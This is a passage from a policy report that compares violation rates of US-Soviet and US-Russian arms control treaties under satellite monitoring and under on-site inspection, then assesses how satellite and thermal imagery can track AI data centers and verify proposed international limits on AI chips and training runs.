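| INF Treaty | Inspection until 2001 | 1988–2019 | 1 (9M729 missile) | About 11 | About 5 years from first tests to complaint | Missile kept; treaty ended |
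| START | Inspection | 1994–2009 | 0 | 0 | – | Expired |
| New START | Inspection until 2020 | 2011–2026 | 0, or 1 with Russia's 2023 suspension | 0 or 3 | None; Russia announced it | Expired |

The Interim Agreement was in force for 5.0 years and the ABM Treaty for 29.7, which makes 34.7 treaty-years under remote monitoring. The INF Treaty lasted 31.2 years, and START and New START 15.0 each, which makes 61.2 treaty-years under agreements with inspection. Each group has one major violation, so the rates are

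remote monitoring: 1 / 34.7 ≈ 0.029 a year

inspection: 1 / 61.2 ≈ 0.016 a year.

On this count, states violated the remotely monitored treaties almost twice as often as the inspected ones. But Russia suspended New START in 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required. If that counts as a major violation, the rate for inspected treaties doubles to 0.033 and exceeds the rate for remotely monitored ones.

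There are good arguments for and against counting Russia's suspension as noncompliance. Washington judged that Russia was breaking the treaty. Baker doesn't decide the question, but notes that the suspension was not an attempt to evade the monitoring secretly. The suspension is also awkward to use in this comparison because treaties with more verification give the parties more obligations to break, and a state can't violate a treaty by refusing inspections it never promised.

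Other reasonable choices change the result as well.

| Counting rule | Remote monitoring | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in each group | 1 in 34.7 years (0.029) | 1 in 61.2 years (0.016) |
| Add Russia's 2023 suspension | 1 in 34.7 years (0.029) | 2 in 61.2 years (0.033) |
| Sort years by whether inspections were still taking place | 2 in 58.8 years (0.034) | 0 in 37.1 years (0) |
| Add the Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1 in 97.9 years (0.010) | 1 in 61.2 years (0.016) |

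Classifying years by whether inspections were actually taking place is the rule most favorable to on-site inspection. INF inspections had ended by the time of the 9M729, so this rule counts the missile as a violation under remote monitoring. Koch and colleagues conclude that governments should not let verification lapse just because relations have improved. That seems sensible, even if INF inspectors might have missed this missile anyway.

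Adding the Limited Test Ban Treaty favors remote monitoring because it has lasted 63 years without a confirmed major violation. If the 1979 flash over the South Atlantic was a nuclear test by a treaty member, the remote rate in the last row rises to 0.020 and the order reverses again.

Treaties with many members are also hard to compare because violations can be counted per calendar year or per year of each state's membership. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Over almost 57 years, that is about 0.12 a year, more than seven times the rate for the inspected missile treaties. But the treaty's members have together spent roughly 8,000 years under it, or one violator in more than a thousand member-years. Most of those years belong to countries that never wanted a bomb, so this rate makes compliance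 look too good, while the yearly rate makes it look too bad.

### How little the counts can separate

Even without these problems, one violation in each group is too few to show a difference. If violations occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number, given a count of one, runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. At the low end, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, and at the high end, the same chance of seeing one or none.

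Dividing by the number of treaty-years gives a 95 percent interval of 0.0007 to 0.16 violations a year for remote monitoring and 0.0004 to 0.09 for inspection. For remote monitoring, that is between one violation in about 1,400 years and one in six years. The two intervals overlap almost completely.

If monitoring made no difference and both groups had the same underlying rate, two violations scattered at random over these 96 treaty-years would still fall one in each group 46 percent of the time. Under the rule that favors inspectors most, both violations fall in years without inspections, which would happen by chance 38 percent of the time. A gap like the one between 0.029 and 0.016 would be statistically significant only if each group had about 24 violations, which at these rates would take some 2,300 treaty-years.

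If anything, these calculations are too generous, because the 96 treaty-years come from the same two rivals, often under several treaties at once. A single change of leadership in Moscow could affect compliance with all of those treaties.

The share of time spent in violation is also similar for the remotely monitored and inspected groups. The Soviet Union had the illegal radar, partly or fully built, for about 8 of the 35 remotely monitored years, or 23 percent. Russia was in breach of the INF Treaty for about 11 of the 61 years in the inspected group, or 18 percent, and including the three years of the New START suspension would raise this to 23 percent. The Soviet biological program violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 of its roughly 51 years, or at least a third.

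The biological violation was much larger than the others and took much longer to detect. One illegal radar and fewer than 100 illegal missiles are small next to a secret industry with tens of thousands of workers. The United States identified the radar within two and a half years and complained about the missile about five years after its first tests, while firm evidence of the biological program took 14 years. In these respects, the remotely monitored missile treaties look much more like the inspected ones than like the Biological Weapons Convention, though the subject of each treaty may explain this better than the monitoring does.

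These figures leave out violations that nobody discovered. If remote sensors caught only half of the major violations and inspectors caught nearly all, the true rate under remote monitoring would be about 0.058 a year instead of 0.029. Without Pasechnik's defection and the end of the Soviet Union, the biological program might still be listed only as a suspicion. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. The first is that a state gains deterrence and prestige by revealing a bomb. The second is that a change of leaders or incentives can lead a state to reveal a program it had hidden, as happened in South Africa and Libya. The first reason is much weaker for germ weapons, which bring a government more disgrace than prestige. It is also weaker for a modest excess of missiles, which benefits a state most if it stays secret.

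### Studies that compare agreements

Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements (nonproliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits and test bans), relying mainly on published reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organization. In each family, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Earlier, weaker systems sometimes failed, most notably the ordinary nuclear safeguards, which missed secret plants.

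This is encouraging, but Baker examined whether monitoring systems noticed violations, not how often states complied. The comparison is also not between satellites and inspectors. The strongest system for test bans is the international sensor network, which works entirely from a distance. Baker draws little from treaties that relied on national technical means alone, because the accusations under them were so ambiguous. No party to a ratified US-Russian treaty is widely believed to have tried the worst violation, keeping an arsenal far above the limits, so neither method has been tested against it.

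Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, scored 19 agreements on conventional forces since 1918. Nine scores measured how much power each agreement gave an implementing body, such as the power to monitor, inspect or enforce. Another rated the agreement's success as 0, 0.5 or 1. Power and success were weakly correlated. Lippert reports 0.12 as the correlation in one place and as its square in another; if it is the square, the correlation is about 0.35, which is still modest.

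One of the nine scores in Lippert's data covers on-site inspection, which allows a rough comparison. The eight agreements that gave inspection powers to their own treaty body have an average success score of 0.75, against 0.55 for the other eleven. Inspections by the states themselves don't count, so the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe both score zero for inspection. Moving both to the inspected group narrows the gap to 0.70 against 0.56. "Success" in this study depends mostly on whether the parties avoided war over the matter in question and how long the agreement lasted, so a treaty could score well even if a party secretly cheated.

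*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes a much broader review, covering treaties of every type, that they and their colleagues published in 2022. They gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, put the results on a common scale and pooled the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, including security, agreements with enforcement mechanisms such as sanctions or expulsion seemed to do better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

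The finding on oversight, which includes monitoring, as Down To Earth's *More harm than good* explains, is weak evidence that checking compliance is useless. The review excluded treaties between two countries, including every US-Soviet missile agreement. It measured whether treaties had their intended effects, and a state can comply fully with a treaty that changes nothing. It also doesn't distinguish satellites from inspectors. The result on enforcement fits the missile cases better, since the United States detected both the radar and the 9M729 and then struggled for years to get anything done about them.

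The Non-Proliferation Treaty has attracted the most statistical work of any single arms agreement. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies, which reached a variety of results, and asks whether the data can settle the question at all. The difficulty is that states with no interest in a bomb are also the most willing to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the list of studies, compared countries year by year and tried to correct for this using estimates of how favorably each government viewed such commitments. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They think one reason is that the treaty spreads information about what states are doing and so makes cheating more costly, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

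Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and also accept IAEA inspections. A statistical comparison of members with non-members therefore measures the combined effect of the promise and the inspections. It can't show how well members would have kept the promise if satellites had been the only means of verification.

Research on treaty design mostly explains why agreements take the form they do. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Barbara Koremenos on provisions for escape and withdrawal, and by Sarah Kreps on how far arms agreements rely on binding legal rules. Koremenos later drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection and tested which problems lead states to write which clauses. This work doesn't measure whether states kept their agreements, or whether they complied better when monitored by inspectors than by satellites.

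### What states choose to inspect

The main problem with comparing compliance rates is that governments choose the monitoring to suit the treaty, and a larger data set would not solve it. Coe and Vaynman found that states trusted satellites to watch fixed silos but wanted inspectors for mobile missiles.

Comparing compliance rates can be badly misleading if governments send inspectors only where satellites work poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that states break easily monitored limits once every 100 years, with or without inspectors. They break limits that satellites monitor poorly six times every 100 years without inspectors and twice with them. The historical record would then show one violation per 100 years under remote monitoring and two under inspection. Inspectors would appear to double the rate of cheating when they had cut it by two-thirds. A government that trusted this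 comparison and relied on satellites everywhere would see violations of the limits that are harder to monitor rise from two to six per 100 years.

Governments also choose how to monitor an agreement according to whom they are dealing with. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, many times the number in the table above. Vaynman argues that states which have cooperated informally may sign an agreement with light monitoring when political change makes them less sure of each other. Rivals who expect cheating will usually sign nothing, but if political change gives them some hope of cooperation, they may sign an agreement with intrusive monitoring. If so, inspected agreements would include more of the parties most likely to cheat.

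The selection is most extreme when a victor imposes the inspections. Koch and colleagues studied four cases of violation: Germany after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. Inspectors worked for at least part of the time in all but the radar case. The study included only violations, so it cannot be used to estimate how often inspection fails. Germany and Iraq had accepted their limits after losing a war, and in three of the four cases the violator cared far more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it.

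The German case also shows that a violation under inspection doesn't always mean inspectors failed to detect it. British and French officials thought Allied supervision of German disarmament had worked, according to Coe and Vaynman, and the British worried about losing sight of German forces as the supervision wound down in the 1920s. Koch and colleagues write that by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty.

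States also choose what to promise. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that they often negotiate treaties that essentially preserve the status quo. The Interim Agreement comes close to this because it left both sides free to add warheads. Its good compliance record may therefore mainly show that neither side had planned to do what it prohibited.

Most of these biases make remote monitoring look better than it is, because governments usually relied on it for large objects and modest commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention offers some evidence of how well satellites work on harder targets. The treaty had no verification provisions, but American satellites still photographed a Soviet germ-weapons test range on an island in the Aral Sea and several suspected plants. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like a vaccine plant from above,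 and even after 14 years of such pictures, it took a defector to explain what the buildings were for.

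## What satellites can show about AI data centers

An AI data center is easier to recognize from above than a germ-weapons plant. Its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs equipment to supply hundreds of megawatts of power and remove the resulting heat. Most of that equipment stands outdoors. Since 2025, researchers have used commercial satellite images to test how well outsiders can follow the construction of such sites, estimate their size and find unannounced ones.

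### Recognizing a data center from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst should look for at "hyperscale" sites, which have a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). Most of their features are recognizable in commercially available images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground.

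| Feature | Appearance from above | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Resembles a warehouse if there is no power or cooling equipment nearby |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and metal frames | Often indoors in China and the Gulf; may serve the neighbors |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain, narrow boxes beside the hall | Capacity may be well below what the site uses |
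| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites draw their power from plants elsewhere |
| Cooling towers | Clusters of blocks with fans several feet across | Easy to confuse with other kinds of cooler |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with grids of small fans | Fans are distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters |

The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI data centers, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because none of these features is enough on its own to identify one.

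Satellites can follow a data center's construction more easily than its operation, because the exterior changes little once the site is finished. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel, add a roof and walls, and then install the power and cooling equipment. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters across, show the clearing and the main buildings. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of computer racks will stand.

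### A construction claim at Ajman

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It said the site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in all, and would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim to have broken ground was accurate.

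On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 had shown bare ground where part of the foundation should have been. This alone was inconclusive, because the builders still had 18 days to finish the work. But images from May 28 and June 10 showed them still covering the foundation with what were probably concrete slabs, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's April statement also moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

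The pictures worked well for checking a site that analysts already knew about. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed only two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, and nothing in it identified the project as a data center.

### Turbines in Memphis

The other case is Colossus, a data center with 200,000 AI chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI's permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025 there were 35, visible in photographs from an airplane sent by campaigners. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

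This case is close to what a treaty would need. A written rule limited the number of large outdoor objects, and the violator backed down within months after an outsider counted them. The Federation of American Scientists says a satellite could have made the same count, but the evidence came from a low-flying aircraft, which a foreign government could have kept out of its airspace. Turbines can also be placed away from the data center they power. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, xAI put turbines for its next data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Mississippi.

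The Memphis images also allowed a rough estimate of the site's power supply, but the estimate relied on a figure from the local utility. The utility had published the capacity of a new substation, about 150 MW. A third substation on the site was about the same size, so an analyst could guess that it would supply another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed this, giving a planned total of 300 MW.

### From cooling fans to computing power

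Epoch AI has a more general way to estimate power, which starts from the cooling equipment. All the heat from the chips has to leave the building, so the capacity of the coolers indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number and width of its fans or the unit's size.
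3. Analysts multiply this by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the coolers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power, the power available to the computing equipment.
4. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most other operators, gives the power capacity of the whole facility.
5. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips.
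6. Analysts convert the chips' total performance into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

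The last two steps depend on which chips are inside. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI often multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment, so the site could hold 100,000,000 / (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,000 chips. If each performs like 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B200 roughly does, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

The power estimates have been fairly accurate in the checks available so far. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

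Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimate came out at 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which is implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious fans outside, yet a single hall can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Analysts can also check American sites against many other records. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including company statements, which put each building's power between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A government trying to hide a site would not publish such records.

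### How far a site could exceed a limit

For Colossus, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against the published 300 MW. The low end is two-thirds of the published figure and the high end is five-thirds. Suppose an agreement capped each site at 300 MW, and the error range grew in proportion to the size of the site. A site of 400 MW would then have a range of about 267 to 667 MW, which includes the legal limit. The low end would pass 300 MW only when the site reached

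300 / (2/3) = 450 MW.

A state could exceed a 300 MW cap by half before satellite images alone clearly showed a violation. If an inspecting state instead objected whenever the high end of its power estimate passed 300 MW, it would accuse states over sites as small as 180 MW.

With the factor of 1.4, the low end of the range exceeds a 300 MW cap on IT power only when the estimate is above 300 × 1.4 = 420 MW. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a site that uses 420 MW has only an even chance of producing an estimate above that. To be caught 90 percent of the time, it would have to use 420 × 1.4 = 588 MW, almost twice the limit. Under the same rule, a site at exactly 300 MW would be falsely accused 10 percent of the time.

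Whether a margin of this size matters depends on how quickly the technology is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 50 percent excess equals about six months of growth. The margin would shrink if the two sides exchanged specifications for their cooling equipment, much as figures from past Soviet tests improved seismic estimates of yield.

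### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test of the method because there are fewer public records. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's analysis of the images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Across two of the zones, four buildings have roofs crowded with cooling towers and chillers. Buildings in the third zone have few or no visible coolers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. The model gave the four heavily cooled buildings a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

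The analysts also looked for signs that the buildings were running. Some cooling fans had colored "ghosts" around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording an image. One picture showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. Based on such signs, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the first building started operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. It projects that the fourth will start in December, based partly on a local government announcement.

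To estimate computing power from cooling, Epoch AI needed information that satellites could not supply. It multiplied 286 MW by the reported share of rack space in use in the area, about 76 percent, to get roughly 217 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW. It then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings contained, estimating about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has some 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four.

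Even this range assumes that the chips are Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 gets 1,475,000 H100-equivalents from 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Horinger gets about 480 per megawatt. If Horinger's three buildings held chips as efficient as Colossus 2's, their 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the cooling towers would look the same in satellite images.

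### Chips and what they compute

In late 2024, two researchers on computing policy, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. Their main objection was that it was hard to tell from the images how many chips a site had, what type they were or how much power they drew. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the images still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and a broad estimate of capacity.

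Epoch AI's results since then have weakened the objection about power, at least for sites with ordinary cooling equipment. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chips. The images of Horinger put an upper limit on how many chips the site could cool, but the chip type came from sales records.

Analysts also have difficulty telling from satellite images what kind of computing a site does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The contrast between the zones at Horinger suggests that this is too pessimistic when AI buildings stand beside ordinary ones, since AI servers can use more than ten times the industry's average power in the same space. But heavy cooling only shows that a building uses a lot of power. Even at a confirmed AI site, the same chips could be training a new model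 or answering questions with an old one, and the two look the same from above. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is renting the chips.

### Heat images

Thermal cameras might show more directly whether a site is running, and perhaps how hard. Until recently they were too coarse to pick out individual pieces of equipment. A thermal pixel from the American satellite Landsat 8 is 100 meters across, about the size of a large building. On March 30, 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, whose thermal pixels are 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings and equipment.

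SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), published before the launch, makes stronger claims. It says the company's images can reveal when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which substation units are carrying a load. It gives no error rates, and it promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although cloud often blocks thermal cameras. A fair test would compare the heat images with metered power use at many sites.

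In the only independent assessment of HotSat-2 so far, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that the satellite would not help much in finding data centers on the seabed, because it records a band of infrared poorly suited to measuring sea-surface temperature. A seabed data center is a much harder target than a hot roof, so this finding reveals little about how well HotSat-2 would work on land. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when sites begin operating, so thermal monitoring is a sound idea, but drones fly far closer to the sites than satellites do.

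Better thermal images would still leave it uncertain whether the heat comes from AI work. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where rows of computers run hot all day without doing any. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the country, some as large as 500 MW.

### Finding sites that nobody has announced

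In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On December 3 Epoch AI estimated the database's share of the world total at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

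Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, and then looks for it in the images, so the 46 percent figure is not the chance that satellites would find a site. For example, after reading that Amazon had buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like ones they had seen in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even a hyperscale site without some idea of where to look.

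China shows how much these leads matter. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to how little outsiders can verify from open sources. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) used building-level data to track more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It notes that published estimates of the country's total differ by a factor of 15.

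Cottier and Bye describe a broad search of China's main data center hubs that found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But in July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site and switched part of it on. The two accounts are compatible if only a small part of the site was running. Otherwise, either the report was wrong or the search missed one of the largest AI sites in the country.

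The best evidence on finding sites from images alone comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. They stress that this threshold rests on a single study.

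Cooling equipment plausibly explains the drop. A 10 MW data center may occupy only about 2,000 square meters but typically has cooling towers or large chiller plants. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside such a small building stand out. A 1 MW site uses chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container.

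The 10 MW threshold is much lower than the 50 to 100 MW that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for its own methods. One reason may be that recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, and 10 of them are secret data centers. A classifier that finds all 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would raise about 1,010 alerts, 1,000 of them false. Someone would have to check every alert, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that satellite images will help most alongside inspections of suspect sites.

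Clymer's results also apply to data centers whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state concealed its data centers, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They don't give a probability. The upper end is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger, one of the biggest AI data centers in China.

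Chip sales also limit what a state could hide. Analysts could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden site, but it would be enough chips for several sites the size of Colossus.

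Remote sensors are most likely to detect a site while it is under construction, when there is bare earth, heavy equipment and frequent deliveries. Teague and colleagues reach the same conclusion even for undersea data centers. But this stage can be short. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus at Ulanqab where builders delivered the first 120 MW within a year, using a cooling design without central chillers. Satellites now pass over far more often than they did in 1981, when work began on the Krasnoyarsk radar. But if a site like this went unnoticed for as long as the radar did, it could have been running for a year or more before anyone found it.

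## What proposed AI agreements would ask of remote monitoring

Finding a data center would be enough to check only some of the rules researchers have proposed for AI. Satellites photograph buildings and power supplies fairly well, so they could help check a cap on the size of data centers. Checking a limit on training, the long computation that produces a new AI model, would require knowing what the chips inside are doing. The table matches four kinds of rule with the past agreements that posed the most similar monitoring problem.

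| Rule | What someone has to observe | Closest past agreement | What satellites could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large sites | Size and power supply of data centers | SALT I limits on silos and radars | Most of the evidence |
| Ban on groups of chips outside declared sites | Where the chips are | INF Treaty; Additional Protocol | Leads on the larger hidden sites |
| Limit on training runs at declared sites | How much computing each run uses | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | A rough ceiling on the site's total computing |
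| Limits on models or algorithms | What researchers and models are doing | Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing |

### A cap on large sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to detect forbidden data centers or training runs. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. The paper calls all five national technical means, a term that arms control diplomats usually reserve for a state's own sensors. Three other methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies, and the last two use chips that report their own location or activity.

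Remote sensing suits a cap on data center sites for the same reasons it suited SALT I. A large data center stays in one place and takes months to build. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could strengthen remote sensing by promising, as in START, to exchange data and not to interfere with sensors.

The SALT I rule on silo dimensions didn't stop the Soviet Union from putting the larger SS-19 into permitted silos, and an operator could likewise put better chips into a permitted building with no visible construction. Under a cap of 300 MW, a site with chips as efficient as those at Horinger would have the computing power of about 144,000 H100s, and one with chips like those at Colossus 2 would have that of about 354,000. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap as chips improved, or accept that it would allow more and more computing power.

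Operators could also divide the work among several legal sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect improved methods of distributed training to let many data centers act as one. An agreement would then need to cap the national total as well as each site, and the other side would have to find nearly every site to check that total.

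### Chips outside declared sites

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Outside monitored facilities, the agreement would ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

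Such a ban has the main advantage of the INF Treaty's lists of sites, because any larger group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever the chips were computing. But 16 H100s would be harder to spot remotely than an SS-20 missile, which needed a special truck. They draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about 600 times less than the 10 MW below which an image classifier began to miss data centers in the one published test.

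Nuclear material is closer in size to AI chips, and inspectors keep track of it mainly by accounting. It also leaves traces, such as the uranium particles that inspectors found at undeclared sites in Iran. AI chips would probably leave much less evidence in a room after somebody removed them.

For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on detecting secret data centers. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they left the plant, much as American monitors counted missiles at Votkinsk. Inspectors would also visit data centers, count the existing chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. They could begin this work immediately. Alternatively, chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but this would require better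 protection against tampering.

The hard part is accounting for the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's records cover about 20 million AI chips, so an audit that was accurate to 1 percent could still miss 200,000, as many as xAI installed in the original Colossus. No audit is likely to rule out unaccounted-for groups of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues would leave that search to intelligence agencies, police, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and their draft explicitly supports US and Chinese efforts to gather their own information. Challenge inspections may be less useful than they look, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

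China's growing chip industry would make it harder for Americans to count the country's chips. The US government can learn a good deal about Nvidia's exports from Nvidia. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could legally buy while it built up its own supply. To count Chinese-made chips, Americans would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

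### Training runs inside declared sites

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Like the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, the prohibition depends on the size of the activity. Stations around the world can detect the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion. A training run produces heat, but the same chips also produce heat when answering customers' questions, so heat alone does not show that a training run is under way.

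Wasil and colleagues think that measuring the energy that reaches a data center could give a rough estimate of its total computing, though it might reveal only large violations. Because the estimate would cover everything the chips had done, it would not show whether any of that work was a forbidden training run.

Some rough arithmetic shows how small a violation could be. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run at the limit takes

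10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours.

A site with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It could finish the forbidden run in about seven hours, using less than 1 percent of the month's computing. Inspectors who had confirmed what the site was doing 99 percent of the time still could not rule out a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about three days. The Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for more than two years but was still years from operating when it was found, whereas a run lasting a few days would leave almost no time to respond. Daley points out that a system gives no useful warning if it discovers a run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Nobody can reliably recall the copies in the way that the Soviet Union could tear down its radar.

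The same figures help explain the limit of 16 chips, because a group that small would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the training threshold were 10²⁶ instead, a single run would occupy the 100,000 chips for 29 days, and an operator would have great difficulty hiding it in the accounts. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, but this makes verification much harder.

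The proposals therefore rely on people and devices inside the data center. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues describe six "layers" of verification for rules on thousands of chips running for months:

- **On the chip.** Built-in security features record what the chip has done.
- **Attached to the chips.** Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, and separate sensors measure quantities such as power use.
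- **Through people.** Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work can each reveal a violation.

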